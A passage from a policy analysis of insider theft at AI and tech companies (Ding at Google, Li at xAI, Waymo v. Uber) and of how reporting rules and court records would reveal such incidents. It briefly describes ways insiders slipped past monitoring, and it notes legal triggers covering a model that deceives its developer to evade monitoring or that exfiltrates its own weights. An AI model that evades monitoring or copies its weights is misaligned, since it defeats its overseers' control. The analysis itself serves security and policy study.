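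An owner can lose thousands of files to theft and still show in court that it took reasonable measures. On RAND's scale, however, the theft of weights by one ordinary employee would be strong evidence against a claim to Level 3. It would not be proof, because Level 3 requires only that a developer would probably stop such an attacker.

A confidentiality agreement can help a company win a trade secret case, but it wouldn't deter the foreign intelligence services among RAND's Level 4 and 5 attackers, because their agents would sign the agreement and then break it.

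### What developers have said about insiders

Developers' public claims about insiders are hard to compare because few developers define "insider". The table lists what four developers have said. Google's entry dates from 2026. The others describe positions from 2025, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has since rewritten its policy.

| Developer | Insiders it aimed to stop | Insiders it excluded | What it said it had achieved |
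|---|---|---|---|
| Google (April 2026) | Insiders in general, for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks | None named | Recommended measures that "may include" insider-risk teams |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Employees without access to systems that process model weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, and insiders working for a state | Said that it had put its stricter security standard into effect |
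| OpenAI (August 2025) | Not specified | None named | Said that it had an insider-risk programme and controls on data leaving its systems |
| xAI (August 2025) | Any motivated attacker who is not a state, which would seem to include employees | None named | Said that its security was sufficient to stop them |

Anthropic was the most informative of the four because it admitted that its standard did not cover everyone. The standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a wider group than the word suggests, because Anthropic applied it to insiders who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or who could request that access. This would probably include many ordinary researchers and engineers. Li helped to train Grok, and Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. Anthropic's standard might well have excluded people with similar jobs there, even if their methods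 were clumsy.

xAI made the boldest claim, and its timing was unfortunate. It published the claim on 20 August 2025, nine days after it says it discovered that Li had copied its files. Li was certainly not a state. xAI might reply that it was promising to protect the model itself and not the source code, or that it had fixed the problem in those nine days. The first reply would make the promise much narrower than it sounds, and the second would be hard to believe without details.

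OpenAI's statement is more modest and easier to accept, but harder to use as evidence of good security. A company can have an insider-risk programme that catches almost everyone or almost no one. The arrest of Alfozan, who is not accused of moving any files, doesn't show which kind OpenAI had.

None of these claims is comparable to a jury's finding that a company took reasonable measures. Google could meet that legal test for a document it never intended to protect against determined insiders. A developer with excellent protection for its weights could also lose a trade-secret case because it was careless with a spreadsheet.

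### From chip documents to model weights

Ding's files described how Google connects its chips into the supercomputers that train models such as Gemini. Some of the designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files were commercially valuable, but nobody could have used them to run Gemini.

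Weights are probably harder to steal than design documents, because engineers need to read design documents to do their jobs, while most employees can use a model without handling its weights. A developer can keep the weights on a few systems and require a second person to approve access, as Anthropic said in 2025 that it did.

The size of model weights also helps protect them. A leading model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, which is too much to paste into a notes app. Anthropic said that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them. That limit would not have stopped Ding from taking his PDFs, which were tiny by comparison. His method of avoiding Google's monitoring is therefore poor evidence about whether someone could have taken Google's weights.

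Other parts of the case are more relevant, because a company usually has one badge system, one set of employee laptops and one team that investigates staff. Google probably doesn't have a separate team to investigate people who might steal weights. If an employee with access to weights had moved suspicious files in December 2023, the inquiry might well have gone to Bradley Fuller, the investigator who took Ding's word that he had deleted everything.

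These shared controls matter most for people authorised to handle weights. Restricting access doesn't stop them, since they already have it, so the company has to rely on limits on copying, a second person's approval, and noticing warning signs in their behaviour. Google did badly at noticing such signs in Ding's case, missing a second job, a borrowed badge and a public pitch in Beijing.

The Ding case should therefore make a reader somewhat more worried about the security of Google's model weights in 2023, but much less worried than if Ding had stolen weights. How much more worried the reader should be depends on how much Google relied on its staff inquiries rather than on technical limits. An auditor with inside access could find this out fairly easily.

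The same reasoning applies to xAI, but the barrier between the two kinds of secret was weaker there. Google employed well over a hundred thousand people and could keep its chip engineers away from its models. According to xAI, Li had access across its whole technology stack, so the controls that failed to protect the code may also have been the main protection for the weights against him.

### How quickly the evidence ages

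Google's staff described their monitoring to a jury in January 2026, more than three and a half years after Ding began uploading files in May 2022. The delay was longer in the older cases. Shiah's trial began four years after he copied Broadcom's files, and Jin's began nearly five years after she left Motorola with her shopping bags.

The best-tested evidence about a company's security is usually the oldest, because trials take years. When xAI sued Li, its account of its controls was only weeks old, but nobody has cross-examined a witness about it.

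Google has had strong reasons to improve its security since 2023. Its staff had to explain the Notes method in public, and any employee who reads the news now knows about it. Google has very likely at least tried to fix this gap, so the case doesn't prove that the method still works.

However, some weaknesses seem to last longer than software. In 2003, Broadcom's policy was to have departing employees sign a certificate about its documents, but prosecutors could not find one that Shiah had signed. About two decades later, Google and xAI still relied on similar statements. An old case is probably better evidence about habits like this than about what a monitoring system can detect.

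### Wouldn't any large company miss someone?

A defender of Google could fairly argue that one theft is not enough to judge the company's security, because an outsider can't tell from it whether the company catches 90% of its thieves or 50%. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in every 10,000 people at a company of 160,000 tries to steal something important each year. If the company catches 90% of those sixteen thieves, it will still miss one or two every year, and eventually one of those will end up in court.

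The argument is strongest when the reader knows only that a theft happened. A court record often also explains why the company missed the theft, and some explanations apply to more than one thief. If Google had missed Ding because an analyst was ill that day, we could learn little from his case about anyone else. But copying and pasting into a notes app would presumably have made the monitoring less effective against any employee who did it. Google might have caught 90% of thieves overall but almost none of those who used this method.

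Jin copied thousands of files in two days without trying to disguise them, and walked out past a camera at midnight. Any company would struggle to catch a cautious employee who steals ten files a week, but one who fills shopping bags should not be difficult to catch. Motorola's failure to catch Jin therefore reflects worse on its controls than the number of thefts alone would suggest.

The Ding record is less useful on the location checks. It is still unclear why Google failed to flag that Ding's badge and laptop were in different places, so we can't tell whether this was a one-off mistake or would have happened with any borrowed badge. The reply to Google's defender is therefore strong on monitoring but weaker on location checks.

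Even a good explanation of one case doesn't tell an outsider how often other people exploited the same weakness. Apple partly disclosed this for its login bug when it mentioned a "few other users". The equivalent for Google would be the number of other employees who had sent notes full of internal documents to their personal accounts. Google could presumably search its logs for this, as it did for Ding's uploads, but it has had no legal reason to publish the result.

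## What would incident reports have said about the same events?

In recent years, lawmakers and regulators have required AI companies to report some of their security failures. In an incident report, a company notifies an authority or the public of a security or safety event. The rules that matter most for frontier developers are a California law, a New York law, the European Union's AI Act and a US securities rule.

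If all four rules had been in force at the time and had covered every company, the two state laws would still not have required a report about Ding's uploads, Li's alleged copying, the former Apple engineer's alleged access or the recorder at OpenAI. The European rules might have required a report about Li, and the securities rule probably would have. Without the court cases, regulators would have learned very little about these events from the required reports.

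### The four rules

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required contents | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury; some kinds of harm or deception by a model | 15 days after discovery | State Office of Emergency Services | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use of the model | Only a yearly anonymised summary |
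| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | Only a yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | "Serious incidents", which in the Code seem to include theft of weights "or associated assets" | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Dates, harm, chain of events and response; later, a root cause analysis | No |
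| US Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgment | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact | Yes |

Both state laws also require a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

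### Stolen weights in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report the exfiltration of a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a company need not report that someone has copied its model unless somebody is hurt as a result.

Suppose a thief copies the weights in March and the developer finds out the next day. The developer doesn't have to report the theft yet. If criminals use the copy in September to plan an attack that injures people, the theft becomes reportable, and the developer has 15 days to report it after discovering that it led to the injuries. But the developer may never discover this, because the thief would run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor. The legislature found that timely reporting is "essential"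 for informing the authorities of emerging risks, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for an injury.

A narrow reporting trigger makes some sense, because lawmakers wrote SB 53 to deal with catastrophes and an emergency office would gain little from hearing about every stolen file. This is a good reason to leave out Ding's chip designs but not model weights. Thefts of frontier models will be rare, and officials could do something useful with early notice.

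If a person copies a model, the theft does not count as catastrophic under SB 53, even if the model is worth billions of dollars. The law counts more than a billion dollars of damage to property, including intangible property, as catastrophic only if the incident involves a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing what would be a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

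One trigger requires no injury or damage at all. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get round monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. (If Ding had been a chatbot, Google might have had to report him.)

SB 53's section on whistleblowers defines the same kind of incident more broadly. There, the theft of weights counts if it leads to property damage or loss, even if nobody is hurt. This definition helps decide which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for handling the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. A security engineer may therefore be protected because her job includes handling the risk of stolen weights, even though her employer does not have to report a theft that hurts nobody.

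She might still bring it to light indirectly. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it stops "internal or external parties" from transferring unreleased weights. It must follow that framework and must not make materially false statements about doing so. An employee in her position who reasonably believes the company has broken these rules can tell the state's attorney general, who can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about a seventh of what Li received from selling his xAI shares, so bad publicity would probably deter a large developer more than the fine.

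### New York's rule used to be wider

An early New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act set a more ambitious trigger for reporting. It covered theft of weights, unauthorised access to them, their accidental release and "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". An incident could qualify before anyone was hurt, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The text also required a yearly independent audit, including an assessment of the developer's internal controls.

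Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to weights as a reportable incident, but it summarises the law before its final amendment. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the whole article and adopted California's requirement of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in the early text.

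New York did keep a shorter deadline than California. A developer has 72 hours to report from when it determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, which makes it harder to delay by investigating slowly. The new office may also consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. It could use this power to ask for more detail, but it is less clear whether it could require reports of thefts that hurt nobody, because the statute defines what counts as an incident.

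Federal law could still override both states' laws. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. According to the National Law Review, Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York finished amending the act three months later. Each state can also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is about as strict, though New York would still get a copy of each report.

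### Does Europe's rule cover theft?

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (*Article 55*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), but it does not specify a number of days. The five-day deadline comes from the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025 to help providers comply.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that providers can show they comply with the Act in other ways. But *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code's risk management rules, names Google, OpenAI and xAI among its signatories. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

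It is hard to tell whether the EU AI Act requires a company to report stolen weights. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention theft. A company could argue that stolen weights are harmed property, but "harm" is an odd word to use when the owner still has the weights.

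The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Its glossary defines (self-)exfiltration as access to "weights or associated assets", or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* interprets this to mean that stealing weights is a serious incident.

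That reading has three problems. The Code applies the deadline where the "involvement" of the company's model led to the breach, which fits an escaped model better than a stolen one. The Act's definition also overrides the glossary's wherever both define the same term. Finally, Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, discusses protecting a model against theft separately from serious incidents that the model causes.

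AI Frontiers' reading is still more likely to be right for companies that signed the Code. The Code's drafters probably would not have mentioned unauthorised actors if they had meant only models that copy themselves. A cautious signatory would report, especially since the Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has issued draft guidance on a similar duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that affect people's safety or rights, but Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the guidance does not address general-purpose models.

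The Code requires much more detail than the state laws do. The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, must include a root cause analysis. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

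### The one report that the public can read

The SEC adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K in 2023. It applies to companies that file public reports with the SEC, such as Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. It was written for investors and has no special provisions for AI. Companies must report a cybersecurity incident if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A cybersecurity incident is an unauthorised occurrence on or conducted through a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them.

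The company decides whether an incident is material, and must do so without unreasonable delay. If it decides the incident is material, it has four business days to file. It doesn't have to give technical details that would hamper its response, and the US attorney general can postpone the filing if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

This rule doesn't require a minimum number of injuries and isn't limited to model weights, so it can cover source code, chip designs and business plans. But the materiality test favours very large companies, because a theft that would ruin a start-up might not matter to Alphabet's shareholders, even if the files were identical.

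### Voluntary disclosure

Companies can also publish more than the law requires. When prosecutors announced the charges against Ding in March 2024, Google said that it had strict safeguards against theft, had found that an employee stole numerous documents, and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. These claims were reasonable, and Google did refer the case about a week after the tip. But the statement didn't disclose that the uploads had begun 19 months before Google found them, or that an investigator had closed an inquiry into the same man three weeks earlier.

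OpenAI has been more forthcoming about a breach at one of its suppliers, the analytics company Mixpanel. In November 2025 it published a notice that the breach had exposed some details of OpenAI's customers. Customers whose data has leaked have reason to expect a notice, and often have a legal right to one. Nobody outside the company has a similar claim when an engineer copies source code. This may be why voluntary accounts of insider incidents are rare and tend to appear during disputes. OpenAI's August 2026 post about Apple's leftover access, for instance, gave useful information about insider security at Apple, not at OpenAI.

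System cards, the documents that developers publish when they release a model, mostly describe what the model can do and how the developer tested it. SB 53 lets a developer use a system card as its mandatory transparency report, which must cover topics such as the model's intended uses, its supported languages and the results of risk assessments. A developer can meet all these requirements without mentioning a theft.

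Developers also share information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model abilities. This could help prevent insider theft. For example, a warning about the Notes method would be useful to any company that gives its staff Apple laptops. But a company would have to describe an embarrassing failure to its competitors, some of whom may be hiring the person responsible. These exchanges aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether members have ever shared an insider case.

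### Running the four events through the rules

The table shows how each rule would have applied to each event if the rule had been in force, the company had been covered, and the allegations were true. It also includes an early version of New York's rule and a hypothetical case in which Li took xAI's weights, which xAI did not specifically allege.

| Event | California and New York | New York's early text | EU Code | Form 8-K, Item 1.05 |
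|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads from Google | No | Unlikely | Probably not | Probably not: an incident, but hardly material to Alphabet |
| Li's alleged copying from xAI | No | Unlikely | Could go either way | Probably |
| Former engineer's alleged access to Apple's storage | No | No | No | Probably not: clearly an incident, but doubtfully material |
| Recorder at OpenAI | No | No | No | Probably not: perhaps not a cybersecurity incident |
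| Invented case: Li copies xAI's weights | No, unless someone is hurt | Probably | Probably | Probably |

The first column is easy to fill in because nobody has alleged that any of the four events involved weights, and none of them hurt anybody. Removing the injury requirement would change the result only for the invented case. To cover the real events, the states would also have to extend their laws beyond weights.

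New York's early text covered failures of controls as well as weights. Google's monitoring arguably had a critical failure when it missed Ding's uploads for a year. But the state would have needed demonstrable evidence that this failure made a disaster more likely, and designs for data-centre chips are only remotely connected to any event that could cause a hundred deaths. The argument for reporting is slightly stronger in Li's case, because a thief with Grok's source code and enough chips and data might eventually train a similar model without Grok's safeguards.

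#### Is source code an "associated asset"?

Li's case is the hardest to judge under the EU Code, because the Code does not define "associated assets." Source code for training and running Grok is closely connected to the model, so it seems natural to include it. Ding's documents fit the term less well, because chip designs and scheduling software support many models.

xAI would have had other ways to argue that it need not report. Li had permission to use the code, so he may not have been an "unauthorised actor", even though he had no permission to take it home. This argument is weak, because the Code's definition of insider threats includes disgruntled employees and industrial spies. He also copied the files from his work laptop, and a laptop may not count as "secure storage". That argument is better, although a company might not enjoy making it to a regulator.

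#### Would investors have cared?

Item 1.05 took effect on 18 December 2023, ten days before the tip about Ding, so it applied to Alphabet when Google found his uploads. Alphabet does not appear to have filed a report about them, which was probably lawful. Its revenue that year was more than $300 billion, and the judge later put Google's compensable losses at less than $190,000. The designs were worth far more than that, but Google still had them, and prosecutors offered no evidence that anyone else had used them.

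xAI was privately owned in August 2025, so it had no such duty. If it had been a listed company, it would have struggled to call the loss immaterial. Its business was building Grok, and it accused Li of stealing the entire code base.

Apple's case falls in between. The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so it doesn't matter that an outside firm ran the storage. It's unclear whether the incident was large enough to report, because dozens of hardware files are a small matter for a company as large as Apple. Apple later asked a judge for an injunction, which required it to argue that it faced harm that money can't repair. It could consistently argue this in court and tell investors nothing, because a loss can be irreparable and still be too small to affect the share price.

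#### A microphone is not a computer breach

Most of these rules don't cover the recorder because it captured speech, and a conversation between executives isn't information in a computer system. A device that only draws power from a television's USB port has also arguably not accessed the company's network. The securities rule could apply if the television was on the network and the device used it to send recordings out.

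The EU Code comes close to covering this kind of attack, since signatories should regularly inspect data centres and other sensitive workplaces for unauthorised people or devices. But that measure protects the systems that hold model weights, and a conference room doesn't hold any. The meetings there may have covered research as valuable to a competitor as the code Li allegedly copied. The physical breach at a frontier developer became public because prosecutors charged someone with a crime, and reporting rules probably wouldn't have revealed it otherwise.

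### What the reports would have left out

Even if Ding's theft had qualified in California, Google could have met the reporting requirements in a few sentences. It could have given the dates, explained why the theft qualified, and written that it had suspended an employee's access after he copied confidential files to personal accounts. That report would have been accurate but would have contained almost nothing about how well Google's security worked.

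California requires the date of the incident and the EU Code requires its start and end dates, but neither requires the date the company discovered it. The reports would therefore omit the 19-month delay between Ding's first upload and its discovery unless Google chose to mention it. That delay may be the most informative single fact in the case, because it shows how well the monitoring worked and needs no interpretation.

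None of the four rules requires a company to report how many other people could have opened the files. The figure of 160,000 came from Ding's lawyers, who wanted to show that Google had been careless, while a company filling in a form has an interest in not appearing careless. Similarly, no form has a box for xAI's decision to let Li leave without an investigation, which the company disclosed only because doing so helped its fraud claim.

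The EU's requirement for a root cause analysis would probably have revealed the most. The analysis must cover "any failures or circumventions" of the company's protections, which in the Code include security measures. Google would have had to describe the Notes method, and probably also the location check that didn't flag that Ding's badge and laptop were in different places. It might have left out the inquiry of 8 December, which a company could do without lying because the inquiry didn't cause the uploads.

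A company also writes its own incident report, and nobody cross-examines the author. Google could have described its location check as accurately as the Ding indictment did without saying whether the alert had gone off. The AI Office could ask, but only if it knew enough about the event to think of the question, whereas a defence lawyer can learn what to ask from a client who was there.

Early reports also get things wrong. Prosecutors had a search warrant, and their count of Ding's files still doubled in eleven months, so a report written within 72 hours would probably have understated the theft. California and New York allow the developer to correct its report later but don't require it, while the EU Code requires updates until the company has dealt with the incident.

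### What reports do better

Incident reports would have come much sooner than the court cases. Google found Ding's uploads at the end of December 2023. With a five-day deadline, a regulator would have received a report in the first days of January, while the public learned of the uploads in March 2024. The gap is smaller for xAI, which discovered the copying on 11 August 2025. A report under the EU Code would have been due by 16 August, twelve days before xAI sued Li. Reports would have come earlier still relative to a criminal trial, since Google's staff didn't explain their monitoring to a jury until January 2026.

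These deadlines start only when the company knows about the incident, so none of these rules would have shortened the 19 months before Google found the uploads. A developer with poor monitoring may look better than a careful one because it discovers fewer incidents to report.

Reporting quickly can also do harm if the report is public. If Alphabet had decided on Friday 29 December that Ding's theft was material, its filing would have been due on 5 January, the day before the FBI searched his house. A public filing could have warned him, and the attorney general might not have been able to postpone it, since the power to delay covers only dangers to national security and public safety. A confidential report to a regulator would have avoided the problem. This is one of the better arguments for keeping the first report secret, but it doesn't justify keeping the report secret after an arrest.

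The second advantage of incident reports is that they don't need a defendant. Courts hear about a theft only if somebody identifies a suspect within reach of the law and thinks a case is worth bringing. A foreign intelligence service will not appear in an American court. In January 2024 Microsoft filed a Form 8-K disclosing that state-backed hackers had read the emails of some of its senior leaders, a week after it discovered the breach. A trial was unlikely to reveal that attack, and could not have done so as quickly.

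Accidents have no defendant either, but the EU Code counts accidental leaks of a model among insider threats. Companies under the Code are also supposed to revise their risk reports to the AI Office when serious incidents or near misses weaken their earlier conclusions, so the regulator could learn of a theft that almost happened. Both state laws also let members of the public report incidents, which would give someone like the stranger who tipped off Google another place to report what they knew. Officials don't have to review those reports, though, only the ones developers send.

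Reports can also contain details that would be dangerous to publish. A company can tell a regulator which transfers its software fails to detect without revealing the method to its own staff. Under the EU Code, the AI Office also receives a description of each model's security measures and the attackers they are meant to stop, along with any available reports from outside security reviewers. It could then compare an incident with what the company had promised, and could notice if three developers had lost files in the same way, a pattern that would not be visible in any single court case.

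The public gets very little of this. California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027 and must combine and anonymise the incidents. There may be too few companies for anonymising to work well. The EU's security chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about five to fifteen providers would fall under its rules, and California's law covers a similarly small group. If one of these companies loses its model weights, officials will have to keep the summary vague to avoid identifying it.

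## What do court records leave out?

Courts publish far more about stolen files than regulators would, but judges seal some documents, and companies often settle before their staff have to testify. Most thefts probably never reach a court, and those that do are not typical.

### What judges keep secret

The owner of a trade secret has to show it to a court while keeping it secret. In a civil suit, the judge usually handles this with a protective order, which lets each side demand the other's documents but limits who may read them. The most sensitive ones often go only to outside lawyers and experts.

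Protective orders probably hide more than sealing does, because most of the documents companies exchange before trial never enter the court's file. The public generally has no right to read an email in a law firm's database until somebody files it with the court.

Federal judges in California follow tests set by the Ninth Circuit when deciding whether to seal a filed document. If the document supports a motion that is more than tangentially related to the merits of the case, whoever wants it sealed must show "compelling reasons". For other motions, including many discovery disputes, "good cause" is enough. A judge who seals a document under the stricter test must explain the factual basis and may not rely on conjecture.

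A genuine trade secret will usually pass the stricter test. A security failure shouldn't pass just because it is embarrassing, but a company can fairly argue that describing exactly what its monitoring misses would help future thieves.

In criminal cases, section 1835 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* also requires judges to make whatever orders are "necessary and appropriate" to keep trade secrets confidential, consistent with other law. Prosecutors can appeal immediately if a judge orders disclosure. The owner doesn't lose legal protection by giving the secret to prosecutors or the court, according to FindLaw's *§ 1835. Orders to preserve confidentiality*. Without these rules, many companies would be afraid to report a theft, so the rules probably lead to more cases as well as more secrecy.

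Protective orders can also restrict the defence. IPWatchdog's *Defending Trade Secrets with Protective Orders* (2020) quotes the legislative history, in which Congress explained that defendants charged with conspiracy should not see the actual secret, because the crime is the agreement to steal. But defence lawyers who can't see a document will find it harder to ask why so many employees had access to it.

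### What Waymo v. Uber brought out

Waymo's February 2017 suit against Uber shows how much information discovery can release. Waymo is a self-driving car company that began as a Google project and, like Google, is owned by Alphabet. It accused Anthony Levandowski, a former manager, of downloading more than 14,000 files to a laptop in December 2015, connecting a memory card to it for eight hours, and then wiping the laptop. He left the next month and started Otto, which Uber bought in August 2016 for a reported $680 million.

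Waymo (2017) said in its complaint that it found the downloads through an internal investigation in the summer of 2016, after several employees had left for Otto. In December, a supplier accidentally copied Waymo on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board, which mattered because it suggested that Uber was using the designs. The complaint describes this email near the start, eleven pages before it explains the investigation, so a reader who stopped there might think that the email exposed the theft.

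The download had left traces, but Waymo did not find them for at least six months, and then only because it had other reasons to be suspicious. Much the same happened at Google, which a stranger tipped off about Ding. News reports can leave out this detail. The Next Web wrote that Google "detected the exfiltration", without mentioning the tip.

Waymo also wrote that it had "at all times maintained stringent security measures" and that only people who needed to know could use the server holding the files. But in 2016, Sasha Zbrozek, the engineer who designed the server, had told Waymo's lawyers that the files were "low-value", that the company had considered hosting them outside Google, and that Levandowski's download didn't "ring the alarm bells" for him.

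Uber's lawyers questioned Zbrozek at the trial in February 2018. They pointed out that logging in copied the entire repository onto the employee's computer, and put it to him that he didn't know whether anyone monitored this. Courthouse News reported his answer: "No. But nobody monitors when you get water from the fridge either." (A colleague admitted taking home an old laser sensor and using it in an art installation at the Burning Man festival.)

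If Zbrozek was right, copying all 14,000 files was routine for a hardware engineer, though wiping the laptop afterwards is harder to explain. But he also told the jury that the server held all the electronics needed for a self-driving car and that there was "a lot of value there". Uber revealed that the day before the suit, a Waymo lawyer had told Zbrozek that Google wanted him to say everything on the server was confidential. Waymo responded that Zbrozek wrote his emails early in the investigation, before it knew that Levandowski had tried to hide the download.

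Waymo first filed the emails with parts blacked out and released a fuller version only after Uber pushed for several weeks, according to Gizmodo Australia. Uber wanted the emails public because they embarrassed Waymo. If a security failure embarrasses both sides, neither has much reason to ask a judge to unseal the records, and the public has to rely on journalists or campaigners to object to the secrecy.

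Discovery also exposed a good deal about Uber, and Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed much of it in his *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber’s Litigation Misconduct* (2018). Before buying Otto, Uber had commissioned outside investigators to examine it. Levandowski appealed to keep their material secret and lost in September 2017. Two weeks later, Uber reported finding about 15,000 more emails and 85 gigabytes of other documents that had once belonged to him. Courthouse News' *Uber Says It Knew About Theft of Waymo Secrets* reported that Uber's lawyers acknowledged that November that people at the company had seen the investigators' report.

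Even so, Waymo never received one important letter in discovery. A lawyer for Richard Jacobs, a former Uber employee, had sent Uber the 37-page letter in May 2017, accusing the company of destroying evidence, hacking and corporate espionage. Alsup learned of it that November only because federal prosecutors, who had interviewed Jacobs in a separate investigation, wrote to tell him. He postponed the trial so that Waymo could investigate.

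### What stayed hidden, and how it ended

Uber tried to move the dispute into private arbitration, which would have kept much of it out of public view (Fortune, 2017), but Alsup refused. Google had already started arbitration against Levandowski, so if Waymo had not also sued Uber, the public might have learned very little and would probably never have known about Zbrozek's remark about the fridge.

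Alsup was unusually keen on openness. When Uber wanted to black out part of an order about Waymo's financial expert, Alsup (2017) held in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* that the passage revealed little beyond what was already public and that readers needed it to understand the expert's mistakes. According to a WardsAuto column, Uber also asked him to close a hearing about Levandowski's right not to incriminate himself, but he made it public.

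Waymo then asked Alsup to close the courtroom for parts of the trial. A group of news organisations objected, and Alsup (2018), in *Order re Motion to Close Courtroom*, mostly sided with them. He had screens that could show exhibits to the jury but not the public gallery, and he told the lawyers to refer to the secrets by number where possible. This was a sensible compromise, since someone interested in Waymo's security could follow the testimony about the server without seeing the circuit boards. But his order on Uber's misconduct cites the unredacted versions of the documents throughout, "with apologies to the public".

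Waymo and Uber settled on the fifth day of the trial, so the jury never decided whether Waymo had taken reasonable measures to protect its files. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, received $245 million in Uber shares, according to Gizmodo.

Alsup had referred the matter to federal prosecutors in 2017, and two years later they charged Levandowski with 33 counts of trade secret theft and attempted theft. He pleaded guilty to one and they dropped the other 32. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* explains that the remaining count concerned a weekly progress update from a company Google Drive, not the circuit boards on Zbrozek's server. (President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.)

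At the sentencing, Alsup called this the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. Yet even after a civil trial and a criminal conviction, no court had made a final ruling on whether Google had properly protected the 14,000 files.

### Thefts that never reach a court

A theft reaches court only if the company notices it, traces it to a person, decides that a case is worth the publicity, and either sues or persuades prosecutors to bring charges.

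Suppose, to use invented numbers, that insiders commit 100 thefts. Their employers notice 40 and trace 20 of those to a person. If one in five of those 20 leads to a court case, the public hears about four.

The cases would also be a skewed sample. The table scales the example up to 1,000 thefts and divides them by how careful the thief was and by how good the company's logs were. All the numbers are invented.

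| Stage | All thefts | Careless thieves | Careful thieves | Good logs | Poor logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Noticed | 400 | 360 | 40 | 300 | 100 |
| Traced to a person | 200 | 180 | 20 | 150 | 50 |
| Filed in court | 40 | 36 | 4 | 30 | 10 |

Careless thieves commit half the thefts but account for 90% of the cases. This may be why the defendants in real cases often seem clumsy. Ding advertised Google's platform on stage, and the Apple suspects allegedly joked about their access in messages they left on company laptops. Someone who photographs a screen with their own phone leaves no record of a file transfer and would be much less likely to end up in court.

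The companies with good logs suffer the same number of thefts as the others but bring three times as many cases, so someone who counted lawsuits would conclude that their security was worse. xAI could sue Li because its staff reviewed the logs and found his upload. A company that never checked its logs would not have found the upload and so would not have sued.

Whether a company discovers a theft probably also depends on where the employee goes next. In July 2016, Waymo's chief executive wrote to the head of human resources, "FYI – two people to Otto...need a plan...". Uber told the jury that the plan was to investigate Levandowski's departure and find grounds for a lawsuit. Uber had an interest in saying this, and the download happened whether or not Waymo had a commercial motive for investigating. But companies investigate hardest when people leave for a rival, so they may never notice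 an engineer who takes the same files home and retires.

Companies with the most embarrassing failures also have the most reason to stay quiet. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's accusation about its missing device files. OpenAI made the accusation three months after Apple sued it. Without Apple's suit, OpenAI might well have kept the loss to itself.

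A lawsuit can be dismissed before it produces any evidence about security, as xAI's suit against OpenAI was. When a case does go to trial, the jury may hear it years after the theft. Levandowski's download took 26 months to reach a jury, and Ding's first uploads took even longer. Court records are therefore missing most of the recent thefts, including some that will eventually lead to cases.

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

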